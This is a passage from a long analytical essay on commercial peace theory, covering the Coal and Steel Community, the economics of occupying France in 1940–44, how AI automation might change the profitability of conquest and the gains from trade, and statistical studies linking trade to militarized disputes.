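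Earlier interdependence had mostly grown out of private business. Governments designed the European Coal and Steel Community with peace in mind, and chose the two industries that had armed both sides in two world wars. Members removed tariffs and quotas on coal and steel traded among themselves. Companies had to report their main investment plans to a High Authority, which was independent of the member governments and could fine companies that broke the rules. French steelworks needed coke from the Ruhr, and West Germany wanted to be free of the controls the wartime Allies had placed on its heavy industry.

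The plan made war more damaging and also eased a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, since France could not rely on a recovered Germany to keep its promises. Shared control made secret rearmament harder and gave France a say in the recovery, and in return West Germany got equal treatment. Neither country could leave without alarming the other. Expectations about trade also improved, because French steelmakers could now plan on German coke without wondering whether a future government would withhold it.

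Peace between France and West Germany is still much weaker evidence for commercial peace theory than it first appears. West Germany had no army until 1955 and had American, British and French troops on its soil, so it could not have attacked France in 1952, whatever the two countries traded. The United States had paid for much of Western Europe's recovery and encouraged its governments to cooperate. It had also promised to defend France through NATO, which West Germany joined in 1955. France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union far more than they feared each other.

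Later events separate these causes only a little. France and Germany remained at peace after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so by then they did not need a common enemy to keep them from fighting. But NATO and American troops stayed, so it is unclear whether the peace would have survived without American protection. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and both faced the Soviet Union, but their economies were much less closely linked than those of France and Germany, and they came near to war over Cyprus in 1974. This suggests that American protection and a shared enemy were not always enough to secure peace. It falls well short of proving that economic ties made the difference, because Greece and Turkey had an active territorial dispute and Greece was under military rule when the crisis began.

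The causes also worked together. France could accept a stronger German steel industry partly because American troops would protect France if the plan failed. Without that protection, French ministers might have worried more about Germany's relative gains and refused. The Community then gave both countries habits and institutions that might have outlasted American protection, but this is untested because the protection has never been withdrawn.

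### Who expects to share in AI abundance

Copeland's theory suits AI abundance better than theories based on current trade do, because most of the abundance is still only expected. Drexler asks whether leaders will believe the forecast, but it will restrain them only if they also believe that their own country will share in the wealth. In his model, the world total grows from 1 unit to 1,000. A state that now holds 0.5 and expects half of the new total would forfeit a gain of 499.5 units by wrecking its prospects. A rival that believed the growth forecast just as firmly but expected others to keep it at 0.5 would forfeit nothing, so promising it a still larger world total would not restrain it.

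Exclusion is worse for a state whose factories, hospitals and armed forces have come to run on foreign AI models and chips. In the example of the state and its supplier, suppose AI multiplies the value of the trade and the loss from a cut-off by ten, to 100 and 200, while war is still worth −5. The state now needs to be 65% sure of continued supply to prefer peace, up from 50%. If the loss from war also rises tenfold, the figure stays at 50%. Growth therefore means a state must be surer of its supply to prefer peace, unless growth also makes war more damaging.

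A supplier could build that trust by giving up some of its power to cut others off, as members of the Coal and Steel Community did when they accepted a common authority. Today's export controls on AI chips instead use that power, whatever their merits as security policy. Copeland has applied his theory to relations between the United States and China, as he explains in the podcast *The Economics of Great Power War & Peace*.

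*Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, which compares Germany in 1914 with China in 2014, warns that leaders who believe history must repeat itself may act on mistaken views of each other and make peace harder to keep. A Chinese government that thought its position was like Japan's in 1941 might give up on trade too early, and an American government that saw China the same way might cut off trade first.

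The coal and steel plan is a more hopeful model, but the United States and China would have to build their version without the outside protector that made the plan less risky for France.

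## Whether conquest pays, and what automation would change

Angell believed that a conqueror could not confiscate modern wealth, because seizing it would destroy its value. Germany's occupation of Western Europe from 1940 to 1944 is the most thorough test of that belief, and the result contradicts it. The best argument that conquest no longer pays relies on changes in production since then, some of which automation might reverse.

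### What Germany took from France

After some looting in the first months, the Germans paid for most of what they took from France, but they paid with French money. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, describe how the system worked:

1. During the invasion, Germany fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark. This overvalued the mark by half or more and made French goods cheap for German buyers.
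2. Germany then charged France 400 million francs a day for the cost of being occupied, far more than the occupation really cost.
3. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the money to a German account. The collaborating French government at Vichy tried to limit inflation by raising taxes, selling bonds and controlling wages and prices.
4. The Germans spent the money on French goods.

The payments took up a very large share of France's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year:

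| Year | Payments to Germany, billion francs | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because the GDP figures miss much of the black market. But the payments exclude goods the Germans seized without compensation. Adjusted for official inflation, the payments came to 111% of France's 1939 GDP. The reparations the Allies realistically expected from Germany after the First World War came to 83% of a year's GDP, and Germany defaulted on them. Germany took so much food from France that adults were living on 1,500 calories a day, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008).

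Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

Angell expected conquest to cause a financial panic that would hurt the conqueror. Such a panic depended on banks and investors being able to move money freely between countries, which governments had largely stopped by 1940. Germany also did not need the profits of French railways and music halls, because it wanted weapons and materials for its war.

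### Liberman's case that conquest can pay

The political scientist Peter Liberman studied this occupation and four other cases in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996): Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, France's occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe after 1945. He found that France supplied about half of what Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, and Germany exploited the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway at even higher rates.

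Liberman concluded that an occupier can extract wealth from a modern country if it is ruthless enough, although most scholars at the time thought that a nationalist population would strike, commit sabotage and work slowly until there was little left to take. Unlike a farmer, who may be able to grow his own food, a factory worker needs wages to feed his family, so the occupier can make him choose between work and hunger. Better transport and communications also make it easier to find and punish people who resist.

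Conquest did not pay in Belgium in the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and Liberman attributed both failures to a lack of ruthlessness. Conquest could also fail to pay if the territory was too undeveloped, or if the occupier put strategic aims ahead of revenue or had too little time for its policies to work. Otherwise, he thought a conquered industrial country could conservatively be counted as worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

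Liberman defined "pay" narrowly, leaving out the cost of the war itself, sanctions by other countries, and the strategic value of the territory. He accepted that conquest usually loses money once the fighting and the reactions of rivals are included. Japan's conquests, for example, brought on the American oil embargo of 1941. His study therefore refutes Angell's claim that a victor can take almost nothing, but not the broader claim that wars of conquest are usually bad investments. Even so, that may not deter a leader who expects an inexpensive victory like Germany's over France, which took six weeks.

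Brooks (1999) argues in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that Liberman's cases may make occupation look easier than it is. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had conquered and held, and a population that gives up quickly in war may also give up quickly under occupation. The British, who fought off a German invasion in 1940, might have been much harder to exploit than the French.

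The Soviet empire is Liberman's weakest case. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, by estimating the subsidy to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year. Liberman replied that the East Europeans spent more than this on armies that served the Soviet Union. Brooks doubts that the Soviet leadership could have relied on those armies, particularly after sending troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Brooks's argument is stronger, although the Soviet Union did extract a great deal from East Germany just after the war.

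In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Liberman could answer that none of them was an advanced industrial economy.

### Why the spoils may have shrunk

Brooks accepts that a ruthless occupier might keep a modern population working. He argues that the occupier would still gain less than Germany did in the 1940s, because the richest countries now produce their wealth differently.

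More of that wealth now comes from what people know. A conqueror can ship a machine home, but it may be of little use without the workers who know how to run it. Skilled workers are also harder to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but he cannot tell whether an engineer staring at the ceiling is working. If the conqueror watches everyone closely to prevent shirking, they will probably come up with fewer new ideas. New ideas also need investors who will take risks, and few will do so under a ruler whom no court or parliament can stop from confiscating their money.

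Production is also more dispersed. A conqueror who took a country with a car industry once got almost everything he needed to make cars. Brooks imagines a conqueror today who gets only the transmission factory. To make cars, he would have to build plants for the other parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad. He could sell the transmissions to the foreign carmaker instead, but the carmaker would fear sanctions, bombing and confiscation, and would look for another supplier.

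Companies also do research across borders. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba, based in three different countries, agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. A country that attacked the home of one of its firms' foreign partners could set back its own technology. A state also has less reason to seize what its companies can buy abroad. By 1989 American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. Brooks gives this as part of the reason the United States has no interest in conquering Canada.

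Much of this is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning. Brooks admits that a strong test is impossible because there are too few cases. Nobody has conquered one of the world's most advanced economies since 1945. One finding about the 1940s does support him. Liberman blamed the decline of the occupied economies on a shortage of raw materials rather than resistance, so even then a conquered factory was worth less without supplies from elsewhere.

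Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones that have a lot of oil, even though oil is fairly easy to extract whoever owns it. They argue that a more productive conqueror needs fewer people and machines to win a war, but each of them would have produced more at home.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects offset each other. Suppose a conquest takes 100 workers who would each have produced 1 unit in civilian work, so the attacker gives up 100 units of output. If civilian productivity rises tenfold and military productivity threefold, the same conquest takes about 33 workers who would each have produced 10 units, and the attacker gives up about 333 units. If military productivity rises tenfold and civilian productivity threefold, the conquest takes 10 workers who would each have produced 3 units, and the attacker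 gives up 30 units.

Coe and Markowitz find that investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian uses since at least 1950, which should make conquest less profitable as countries grow richer. They used the costs of comparable wars to estimate what the United States and Iraq could gain by conquering the oil and gas reserves of the Persian Gulf. They conclude that conquest is now generally unprofitable for highly productive states, even when the target is this tempting.

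AI might weaken this result. If the same AI systems and robots can work in factories and fight wars, civilian and military productivity could rise together. In the example, a tenfold rise in both leaves the cost of conquest at 100 units but multiplies the attacker's income by ten, so the war would take one-tenth the share of its income that it did before.

### If machines do the work

Some writers on AI think automation would make conquest profitable again. Today, most of an economy's value comes from people's work. People are hard to control, and war kills or scatters many of them, so a powerful state usually does better by trading with its neighbours. Once AGI can do nearly all work, human labour will be worth no more than the cost of running a machine that can replace it. People will then live mainly on income from land, minerals and machines, which are much easier to seize than skills.

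In one version of the argument, if the United States occupied Mexico today, it would destroy much of what Mexicans produce and lose an important trading partner. With AGI, it could take the land and minerals and put copies of its own AI systems to work on them, so it would no longer need the Mexicans' labour or consent.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that with capable AI and humanoid robots, a country's production and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. A small country could then, in principle, have the workforce to run a large conquered one. The essay describes a worst case that he considers unlikely.

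All this is conjecture, since no automated economy exists to conquer. If it is right, automation would remove several of the obstacles Brooks describes. A conqueror with its own AI would not need local engineers to operate captured machines, or have to guess whether they were really working. It would also have few workers to intimidate, so it would not need the ruthlessness Liberman thought essential, and conquest could become attractive to governments unwilling to starve people into obedience.

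However, the argument assumes that captured machines keep running. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 60 from labour and 40 from property, and an occupier can take 30% of the labour share and 90% of the property share. The occupier collects 54 units. If automation changes the split to 10 from labour and 90 from property, it collects 84. But if the invasion halves the automated economy's output, the occupier collects 42, less than before automation. In this example, automation makes conquest more profitable only if the captured economy keeps more than about 64% of its output.

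Whether it could do so depends on what the economy consists of. Nobody has tested the following judgements, and some of them could change as technology improves:

| Asset | What its owner could do before losing it | What a conqueror would need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland, oil and ore | Burn or wreck the equipment, though the land and deposits remain | Equipment and labour, which it could bring |
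| Data centre | Erase the AI models and lock or destroy the chips | Electricity, cooling, software and replacement chips |
| Chip plant | Disable a few essential machines | Foreign machinery, chemicals and designs, and experts or AI systems that can run the plant |
| AI model | Delete it or send a copy abroad | Enough computing power to run it |

A chip plant resembles the transmission factory that Brooks imagines, because even the leading producers depend on foreign suppliers. AI models may be even harder to capture. Brooks recalls that when Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, they found the money had already left the country electronically. An owner could similarly move or delete an AI model before invaders reached it. Stealing a copy remotely might also be easier than invading, which would give a rival less reason to invade.

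An occupier can threaten a worker with hunger, but it can't threaten a data centre whose owner has locked the machines or erased the models. It could instead threaten the people who hold the passwords, so a defender might be safest keeping some of those people, or some essential part of the system, in another country. The occupier may also need to check any captured AI system that still runs, because the system could be secretly serving its former owners. That would resemble the hidden shirking of workers under occupation, but it would be more dangerous.

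The case for seizure looks strongest for land and minerals, because a defender cannot move them and a conqueror could bring its own robots to work them. Oil is the closest example today, since an oilfield can yield a large income with few workers. Powerful states have mostly left weak oil producers in control of their fields, which suggests that ease of extraction alone is not enough to prompt conquest. But Coe and Markowitz's explanation for this restraint depends on what war costs a productive country, and AI may lower that cost relative to income.

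Abundance could also reduce the temptation to seize minerals. If AI finds cheap substitutes for scarce minerals, or makes it practical to mine asteroids, a neighbour's deposits will be worth less. Drexler expects rich states to lose interest in such deposits, while the argument for seizure depends on minerals becoming more valuable as everything else becomes cheap. Both could be right at different times, because a country could multiply its factories long before it had an alternative to the ores they use.

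### Trade with a country that can make everything

Automation might also weaken the other half of the case for peace, which is that trade offers more than conquest. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an online essay that describes itself as fairly speculative, argues that AGI could give one nation an overwhelming lead in productivity. Other countries would then lose their comparative advantages, the gains from trade would shrink, and the leader would have less reason to uphold international rules. The essay contrasts "maritime" powers, which depend on trade, with "continental" ones, which try to be self-sufficient. By its reasoning, AGI could make self-sufficiency more attractive.

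Taken literally, the claim about comparative advantage is wrong. A country has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make it with fewer resources than another country can, and a comparative advantage if making it means giving up less of other goods than the other country would. Even a country with an absolute advantage in everything can't have a comparative advantage in everything.

Suppose A and B have equal workforces. A can make 100 units of steel or 200 of food, or some mixture, while B can make 10 of steel or 40 of food. A is better at making both, but it gives up half a unit of steel for each unit of food it makes, while B gives up only a quarter. If A trades steel for all 40 units of B's food, at a third of a unit of steel each, it gives up 13.3 units of steel instead of the 20 it would give up by making the food itself. A gains 6.7 units, or about 7% of the steel it could make.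 B gets 13.3 units of steel instead of the 10 it could have made itself.

Suppose that AI multiplies A's output of both goods by 100 and leaves B's unchanged. Trade still benefits both, and at the same price A still gains 6.7 units of steel. But A can now make 10,000 units, so its gain is less than 0.1% of its capacity. A could therefore end the trade and lose almost nothing, while B would still lose a quarter of its steel. The essay is right about the incentives, at least in this case.

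This result depends on AI staying in one country. If B's output also rose a hundredfold, A would gain 670 units from trade, or about 7% again. Cheap or widely shared AI could therefore preserve the mutual dependence that the essay predicts will disappear, if the two countries' relative costs still differed. If both used the same AI systems and robots to make everything at the same relative cost, they would gain nothing from this kind of trade.

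B's position also improves if it owns something that A cannot make, such as a rare mineral. As A's industry grows, it needs more of the mineral and has more to lose if supplies stop. But a conqueror with its own robots could exploit a mineral deposit more easily than any other asset, so A might prefer seizing the deposit to buying from B. Copeland's theory suggests this is more likely if A comes to doubt that B will keep selling.

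Carvalho also suggests that it could become efficient to replace people with machines even in work where people have a comparative advantage, if the energy that supports a person would produce more in a machine. He has workers in mind, but the point applies to countries too. Comparative advantage guarantees that B can sell something to A, but the price may be too low for B's people to live on, and A may prefer to put robots on B's farmland rather than buy from B's farmers.

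### Taking wealth and denying it to a rival

A state that cannot use a rival's data centres may still want to stop the rival from using them. Nazi policy in France, for example, was at first to remove most of the country's industry and return it to farming, as Occhino and colleagues explain. The policy changed only when the war in Russia dragged on and Hitler accepted that Germany needed French factories running at full capacity.

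Liberman counted only what an occupier collects and deliberately excluded the benefit of neutralising a hostile neighbour. So even if automated wealth proves impossible to steal, some economic motives for attack will remain. Suppose A and B each have 100 units, and A can destroy 80 of B's while losing 20 of its own. A ends up with 80 units, poorer than before but four times as rich as B. An attack makes no sense for a government that cares only about absolute gains, but it might tempt one that cares about relative gains or fears what B will do with its wealth.

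Measures against theft do little to discourage an attacker that wants to destroy B's industry. If B can disable its own chip plants when an invasion begins, an attacker hoping to seize them has less reason to invade, but a saboteur would still get what it wanted. B could protect itself better by spreading its plants out, keeping spare capacity in friendly countries and making repairs quick, since these reduce what an attacker can destroy as well as what it can take.

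Denial is also possible without an invasion. An attacker might need only missiles or malicious software, which nuclear weapons deter less reliably than they deter conquest. A supplier need not attack. Carvalho imagines AI companies that could cut a country off from essential applications, with an effect like a national strike. A supplier as rich as A in the trading example would lose very little by doing this.

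## Statistical studies of trade and military disputes

According to commercial peace theory, a state has little economic reason to avoid fighting a rival if it would lose almost nothing by ending their trade. Case histories are a poor test of this theory because each covers only a few pairs of states and offers many possible causes. Since about 1980, political scientists and economists have tested it on thousands of pairs at once. Most have found that pairs with more trade have fewer militarized disputes, but they disagree about how to measure dependence, whether trade causes the peace, and how trade with the rest of the world affects disputes.

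### How the studies work

For each dyad-year, such as India and Pakistan in 1965, researchers record how much the two states traded, how far apart they are, and whether they had a dispute. From these data they estimate an equation that gives the probability of a dispute for any values of the other variables. The estimated effect of trade is how much that probability changes when trade changes and everything else in the equation stays the same.

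A billion dollars of trade matters more to a small economy than to a large one, so researchers usually divide a country's trade with its partner by its GDP. If two countries with GDPs of 100 and 1,000 trade 10 units a year, that trade is worth 10% of GDP to the smaller economy and 1% to the larger. Most researchers use the lower figure, assuming that the state with less to lose is freer to start a fight. Hauser (2006), in *A Little Bit Louder Now*, objects that this figure ignores how dependent the other state is, so two countries that each depend on the other for 1% of GDP get the same score as the unequal pair.

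The equation also has to control for other influences on disputes, and distance is one of the most important. Neighbours trade more than distant countries do, but they also fight more, because they have borders to quarrel over and armies that can reach each other. A study that ignored distance could make trade appear to cause disputes. Most researchers also control for alliances, democracy and the balance of military power.

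### Oneal and Russett's results

John Oneal and Bruce Russett set the pattern for much of this research in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997). They studied the years 1950 to 1985 and included only neighbours and pairs containing a major power, because most other pairs had little opportunity to fight. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, used the same data, with 19,752 dyad-years, and added a count of the international organisations to which both states belonged. They estimated the yearly chance of a dispute between two neighbours who were average in other respects:

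| Change from the average pair of neighbours | Chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.3% |
| Trade one standard deviation higher, as a share of the less dependent state's GDP | 6.5% |
| The same, with the trend in trade also one standard deviation higher | 5.8% |
| Both states fully democratic | 6.1% |
| One state fully democratic, the other fully autocratic | 13.9% |
| Equal military capabilities, instead of the average ratio of 163 to 1 | 12.3% |

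A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The study's coefficients imply that one standard deviation of trade was about 0.9% of GDP, and that an increase of that size went with 30% fewer disputes. That is a large effect for so little trade, so trade may partly be a sign of good relations that the equation doesn't capture.

The estimate was also uncertain. If trade had no effect, chance alone would produce a link this strong about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%. It fell below 3% when Russett and colleagues accounted for how long each pair of countries had been at peace, but the trend in trade then had no clear effect.

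Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, extended the period studied to 1885–1992 and again found fewer disputes between states that depended more on each other's trade. They also found that when the world as a whole was more interdependent, the risk of conflict was lower for all pairs of states.

For the years 1885–1913 and 1920–38, Oneal and Russett had trade figures for only 61% of pairs of countries. They left out all but the first year of each world war, and missing data removed most of the pairs that fought in Korea, in Vietnam and between Israel and the Arab states. They think the missing data make their result look weaker than it should, since many of those enemies did not trade. They are probably right, but the gaps also make their result an even poorer guide to large wars than dispute data usually are.

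### Why Barbieri found the opposite

Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) covers 14,341 dyad-years from 1870 to 1938, including 270 disputes and 14 wars. She found that extensive interdependence made disputes more likely and had no influence on whether wars occurred. Trade was most likely to bring peace when the two partners depended on each other. With only 14 wars, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on war, so that finding is weak evidence either way.

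Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Barbieri divided a country's trade with its partner by its total trade instead of by its GDP. As Hauser explains, she then combined the two countries' shares in three steps:

1. She multiplied the shares and took the square root, to measure how important the relationship was. Shares of 40% and 10% give 0.2.
2. She subtracted the difference between the shares from 1, to measure how equal they were. This gives 0.7.
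3. She multiplied the two results to measure interdependence, which gives 0.14. Two countries with equal shares of 20% would score 0.2.

Measuring trade with a partner as a share of total trade rather than GDP can reverse which of two countries ranks as more dependent. Two countries might each have a GDP of 100. One is nearly closed, with total trade of 4, of which 2 is with a neighbour. The other is open, with total trade of 100, of which 10 is with a neighbour. Barbieri's method, which divides by total trade, gives the closed country a share of 50% and the open one 10%. Oneal and Russett's method, which divides by GDP, gives them 2% and 10%. If closed countries also have more disputes for other reasons, the first method could make dependence appear to increase disputes and the second could make it appear to reduce them, even with the same data.

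Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, argues that a partner's share of total trade, which Barbieri uses, is a poor measure of interdependence. This seems right for testing opportunity cost, because a closed country has much less trade to lose than an open country with the same share. The share still contains other useful information, since a country that does half its trade with one partner may struggle to replace that partner.

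Measurement does not explain the whole disagreement. *Measure for Mis-measure* (Barbieri and Peters 2003) rejects that explanation, partly because the comparison behind it used measures incompatible with Barbieri's. Hauser reports that Barbieri still found more disputes between more interdependent pairs when she measured trade as a share of GDP in a 2002 book, both before the Second World War and during the Cold War. She also found that disputes between heavier traders were more likely to escalate to war, although they caused fewer battle deaths and more often ended in a negotiated settlement.

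The results also depend on which pairs of countries are studied. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, used their critics' methods and found that trade had no effect across all pairs, but reduced disputes between neighbours and in pairs that included a major power. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, add that Barbieri did not control for distance, which strongly affects both trade and conflict. She controlled for shared borders, but countries can be close without sharing one.

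Hauser lists about 30 studies, most of which link trade to less conflict. Many use the same records of disputes and similar methods, so they are not independent confirmations. In Hauser's own tests, by contrast, states were more likely to start a conflict with a partner if they traded more with it.

### Do peaceful states simply trade more?

A company that expects two countries to fight has good reason to do less business between them. Trade between likely enemies will then be low before any dispute begins, and a researcher could mistake their hostility for a result of the low trade. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, credit this argument to the political scientist James Morrow. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* raises the related concern that political alignment and distance affect both trade and war.

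Researchers often use trade figures from a year or more before a dispute, so that the dispute itself cannot have reduced them. This does not help if companies expected the dispute long before and had already cut their trade. Martin and colleagues estimated that trade during a dispute was more than 35% below the level expected from the two countries' sizes, distance and other ties, and that it took about 17 years to recover. In some of their tests, trade was already low in the three years before a dispute, but this early drop was not statistically significant when they changed the benchmark country from the United States to Switzerland.

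In 2001, Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon took another approach, comparing each pair of countries only with itself at other times. They pointed out that India and China trade less than expected for their size and shared border, partly because the Himalayas lie between them, and that standard equations cannot capture every such factor. When they gave each pair its own baseline, the effect of trade on disputes disappeared.

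However, their method discards every pair of countries that never had a dispute, because such a pair shows no change to explain, and only 201 pairs remained. Hauser reports that Oneal and Russett then extended the period back to 1885, which left 388 pairs, and that the effect returned. The longer record is better evidence, but the method still discards the pairs that trade may have kept at peace throughout.

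In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny addressed reverse causation by estimating two equations together, one in which trade affects disputes and another in which disputes affect trade. They found that disputes reduced trade but trade did not reduce disputes. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the size of two countries and the distance between them influence both trade and fighting, so both equations must include them. When they included size and distance in both, they found that trade and disputes each reduced the other.

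The correction is sensible, because large neighbours tend to trade a lot and have many disputes, so leaving out size or distance can hide an effect of trade in reducing conflict. But a finding that depends on getting one or two controls right is not very secure. In Gartzke's tests, the effect of trade also loses statistical significance once he adds measures of financial markets and development. Hegre and his co-authors also argue that if fighting damages trade, rational leaders should take that loss into account. This is a reason to expect some restraint, but the loss may be too small to change a decision.

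### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

World trade grew rapidly after 1950, yet states continued to have militarized disputes. One explanation, from Martin and colleagues, is that trade with a potential enemy makes war with it more costly, but trade with other countries makes that enemy easier to replace as a trading partner.

In their model, negotiations sometimes fail for the reason Fearon gave, that governments have secrets and a motive to bluff. They fail less often when war would cost more. If war does not disrupt trade with third countries, the model gives a country's loss from war, as a share of its welfare, as approximately

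λ + λ(1 − m)/(σ − 1) + τb.

Here λ is the share of each country's output that the war destroys, b is the share of its spending that goes to imports from the enemy, and m is the share that goes to imports from everyone else. The cost of trading with the enemy rises by τ, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between products. The formula adds up the losses from destroyed output, from having fewer home and enemy products to choose from, and from paying more for whatever the country still buys from the enemy.

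As an illustration, suppose that war destroys 10% of output and raises the cost of trading with the enemy by 6%, and that σ is 8, which is close to many estimates:

| Imports from the rival | Imports from everyone else | Loss from war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 45% | 11.1% |

A country loses more from war if it doubles its imports from the rival, and less if it buys more from everyone else. Both changes are small compared with the 10% of output that the war destroys directly. They might still change the outcome of a negotiation that was close to failing, but we can only learn from data whether they matter in practice.

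Martin and colleagues used 223,788 dyad-years from 1950 to 2000, of which 1,223 involved a display of force, a use of force or a war. They then asked how the risk in 2000 would have differed if trade had returned to its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average yearly chance of a dispute was:

| Trade between the two countries | Trade with everyone else | Chance of a dispute |
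|---|---|---|
| As in 2000 | As in 2000 | 4.46% |
| As in 1970 | As in 2000 | 4.81% |
| As in 2000 | As in 1970 | 3.41% |
| As in 1970 | As in 1970 | 3.67% |

By this estimate, 30 years of globalisation raised the risk of military conflict between nearby countries by about a fifth. The effect almost vanished for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Most pairs that far apart have little to fight about, so their average is a poor guide to the risk between the United States and China.

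To address reverse causation, they looked for influences on trade that were unrelated to the two countries' own quarrel. One was the tariff reductions that the European Economic Community began giving poor countries in 1971. The other was a measure of the pair's remoteness from large economies, which changes as other countries grow. Using only the changes in trade that these influences predicted, they again found that the two kinds of trade had opposite effects. The method is an improvement, although a fast-growing country nearby could also affect the risk of war by protecting one side or selling it weapons.

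The evidence that trade with other countries raises the risk of a military dispute between two countries is more consistent than the evidence that trade between the two lowers it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time, without using outside influences on trade, trade between the two had no clear effect. They plausibly attribute this to poor records of trade between enemies. In a test limited to wars, both effects had the expected direction, but the evidence for the effect of trade between the two countries was again weaker. Missing data also removed 319 of the 453 cases in which a pair was at war in a given year.

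Oneal finds that general openness reduces conflict, which contradicts Martin and colleagues. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, suggests that openness may partly be a proxy for country size, because small countries usually trade a larger share of their output and have less capacity to fight far from home. Martin and colleagues still found that openness raised the risk of conflict when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes most differences in size. This favours their result but does not settle the matter.

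They make an exception for world wars. If two coalitions contain most of the world's economies, neither can easily replace the other's goods, so the more the coalitions trade with each other, the more they would lose by going to war. Globalisation could then make local wars more likely and a world war less likely. They could not directly test the prediction about world wars.

### Alliances and trading blocs

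Other countries may join the fighting as well as serve as alternative suppliers. Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei model this in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2015). In their model, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade. Alliances take resources to maintain, so countries drop any they do not strictly need, and eventually a country becomes weak enough to attack. Trade gives countries a reason to keep the extra allies and more to lose by turning on them.

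Jackson and Nei report that the number of wars per pair of countries per year was about a tenth as high from 1950 to 2000 as from 1820 to 1949, while trade and alliances became denser and more stable. They also find that countries that traded heavily with their allies were less likely to fight anyone. The timing fits their model, but nuclear weapons arrived in the same period and may explain much of the change. Still, unlike Martin and his co-authors, they consider that a third country can both make a rival's goods easier to replace and help deter the rival from attacking.

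The two models have different implications for a world economy that splits into blocs. If the United States and China traded less with each other and more with their own partners, both changes would make a war between them less costly in the model of Martin and colleagues, while trade agreements within each bloc would make war there less likely. In Jackson and Nei's model, trade within a bloc can strengthen its alliances and so discourage attacks from outside. Governments can also respond to the danger by signing free trade agreements. Martin and Mayer found that openness to the whole world increases the political incentive to do so, because it lowers the cost of a conflict with any one partner.

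*Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, a recent working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that governments have increasingly replaced military confrontation with economic coercion over the past decade. The trade-weighted share of hostility that takes the form of sanctions and similar measures has nearly doubled. Military conflict and trade hostility both greatly reduce trade, and retaliation adds to the losses over several months. Routine diplomatic friction has no such effect.

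If this shift continues, counts of militarized disputes will become harder to interpret. A government that imposes sanctions instead of moving troops may lower the count even though its relations with its rival are no better. The sanctions might prevent a fight by giving the government another way to apply pressure, but they also reduce the trade that could restrain both sides in the next crisis.

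### How far the results apply to an AI economy

If AI multiplied a country's GDP by ten while its trade with a rival only doubled, trade that had been worth 5% of GDP would fall to 1%. Oneal and Russett's results would then predict more disputes, even though both countries would be richer and trade more than before. This prediction is very uncertain, because they estimated the effect from ordinary economies, and AI could change how much a country depends on trade that makes up a given share of its GDP. A country might spend very little of its income on foreign chips and still be unable to run its factories without them.

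The kind of goods also matters because some, such as microchips, may do much more than others, such as shoes, to strengthen a rival. The usual trade figures count a dollar of each equally. *Microchips and sneakers*, a study of trade and shifting power, finds support for the idea that trade's calming effect can fade as the weaker partner becomes better able to exploit its gains.

The argument that trade with everyone else makes a rival replaceable also assumes that other countries' goods can replace the rival's. Martin and colleagues warn that the effect might reverse for goods that producers need in combination, such as parts from several countries that go into one machine. Chip plants depend on foreign machinery and chemicals, so wider trade could leave a country with more suppliers it cannot do without, and conflict with any one of them could halt production.

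Their formula also shows that self-sufficiency would not necessarily keep a country's losses in war small. With the figures used above, a country that imported nothing would still lose 11.4% of its welfare in a war, because it would depend entirely on its own output. If dispersing and defending data centres and factories well reduced the destruction from 10% to 2% of output, the loss would fall to 2.3%. In this model, the AI economy's vulnerability to attack matters much more than how much it trades.

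Most of these studies also hold military power constant when they estimate the effect of trade, but AI might change both trade and power at once. In Russett and colleagues' data, countries of equal power have more disputes, so a large AI lead could reduce disputes if the weaker side gave way. But the ratio of power in a single year does not show how fast that ratio is changing, and rapid change creates the motive for a preventive attack.

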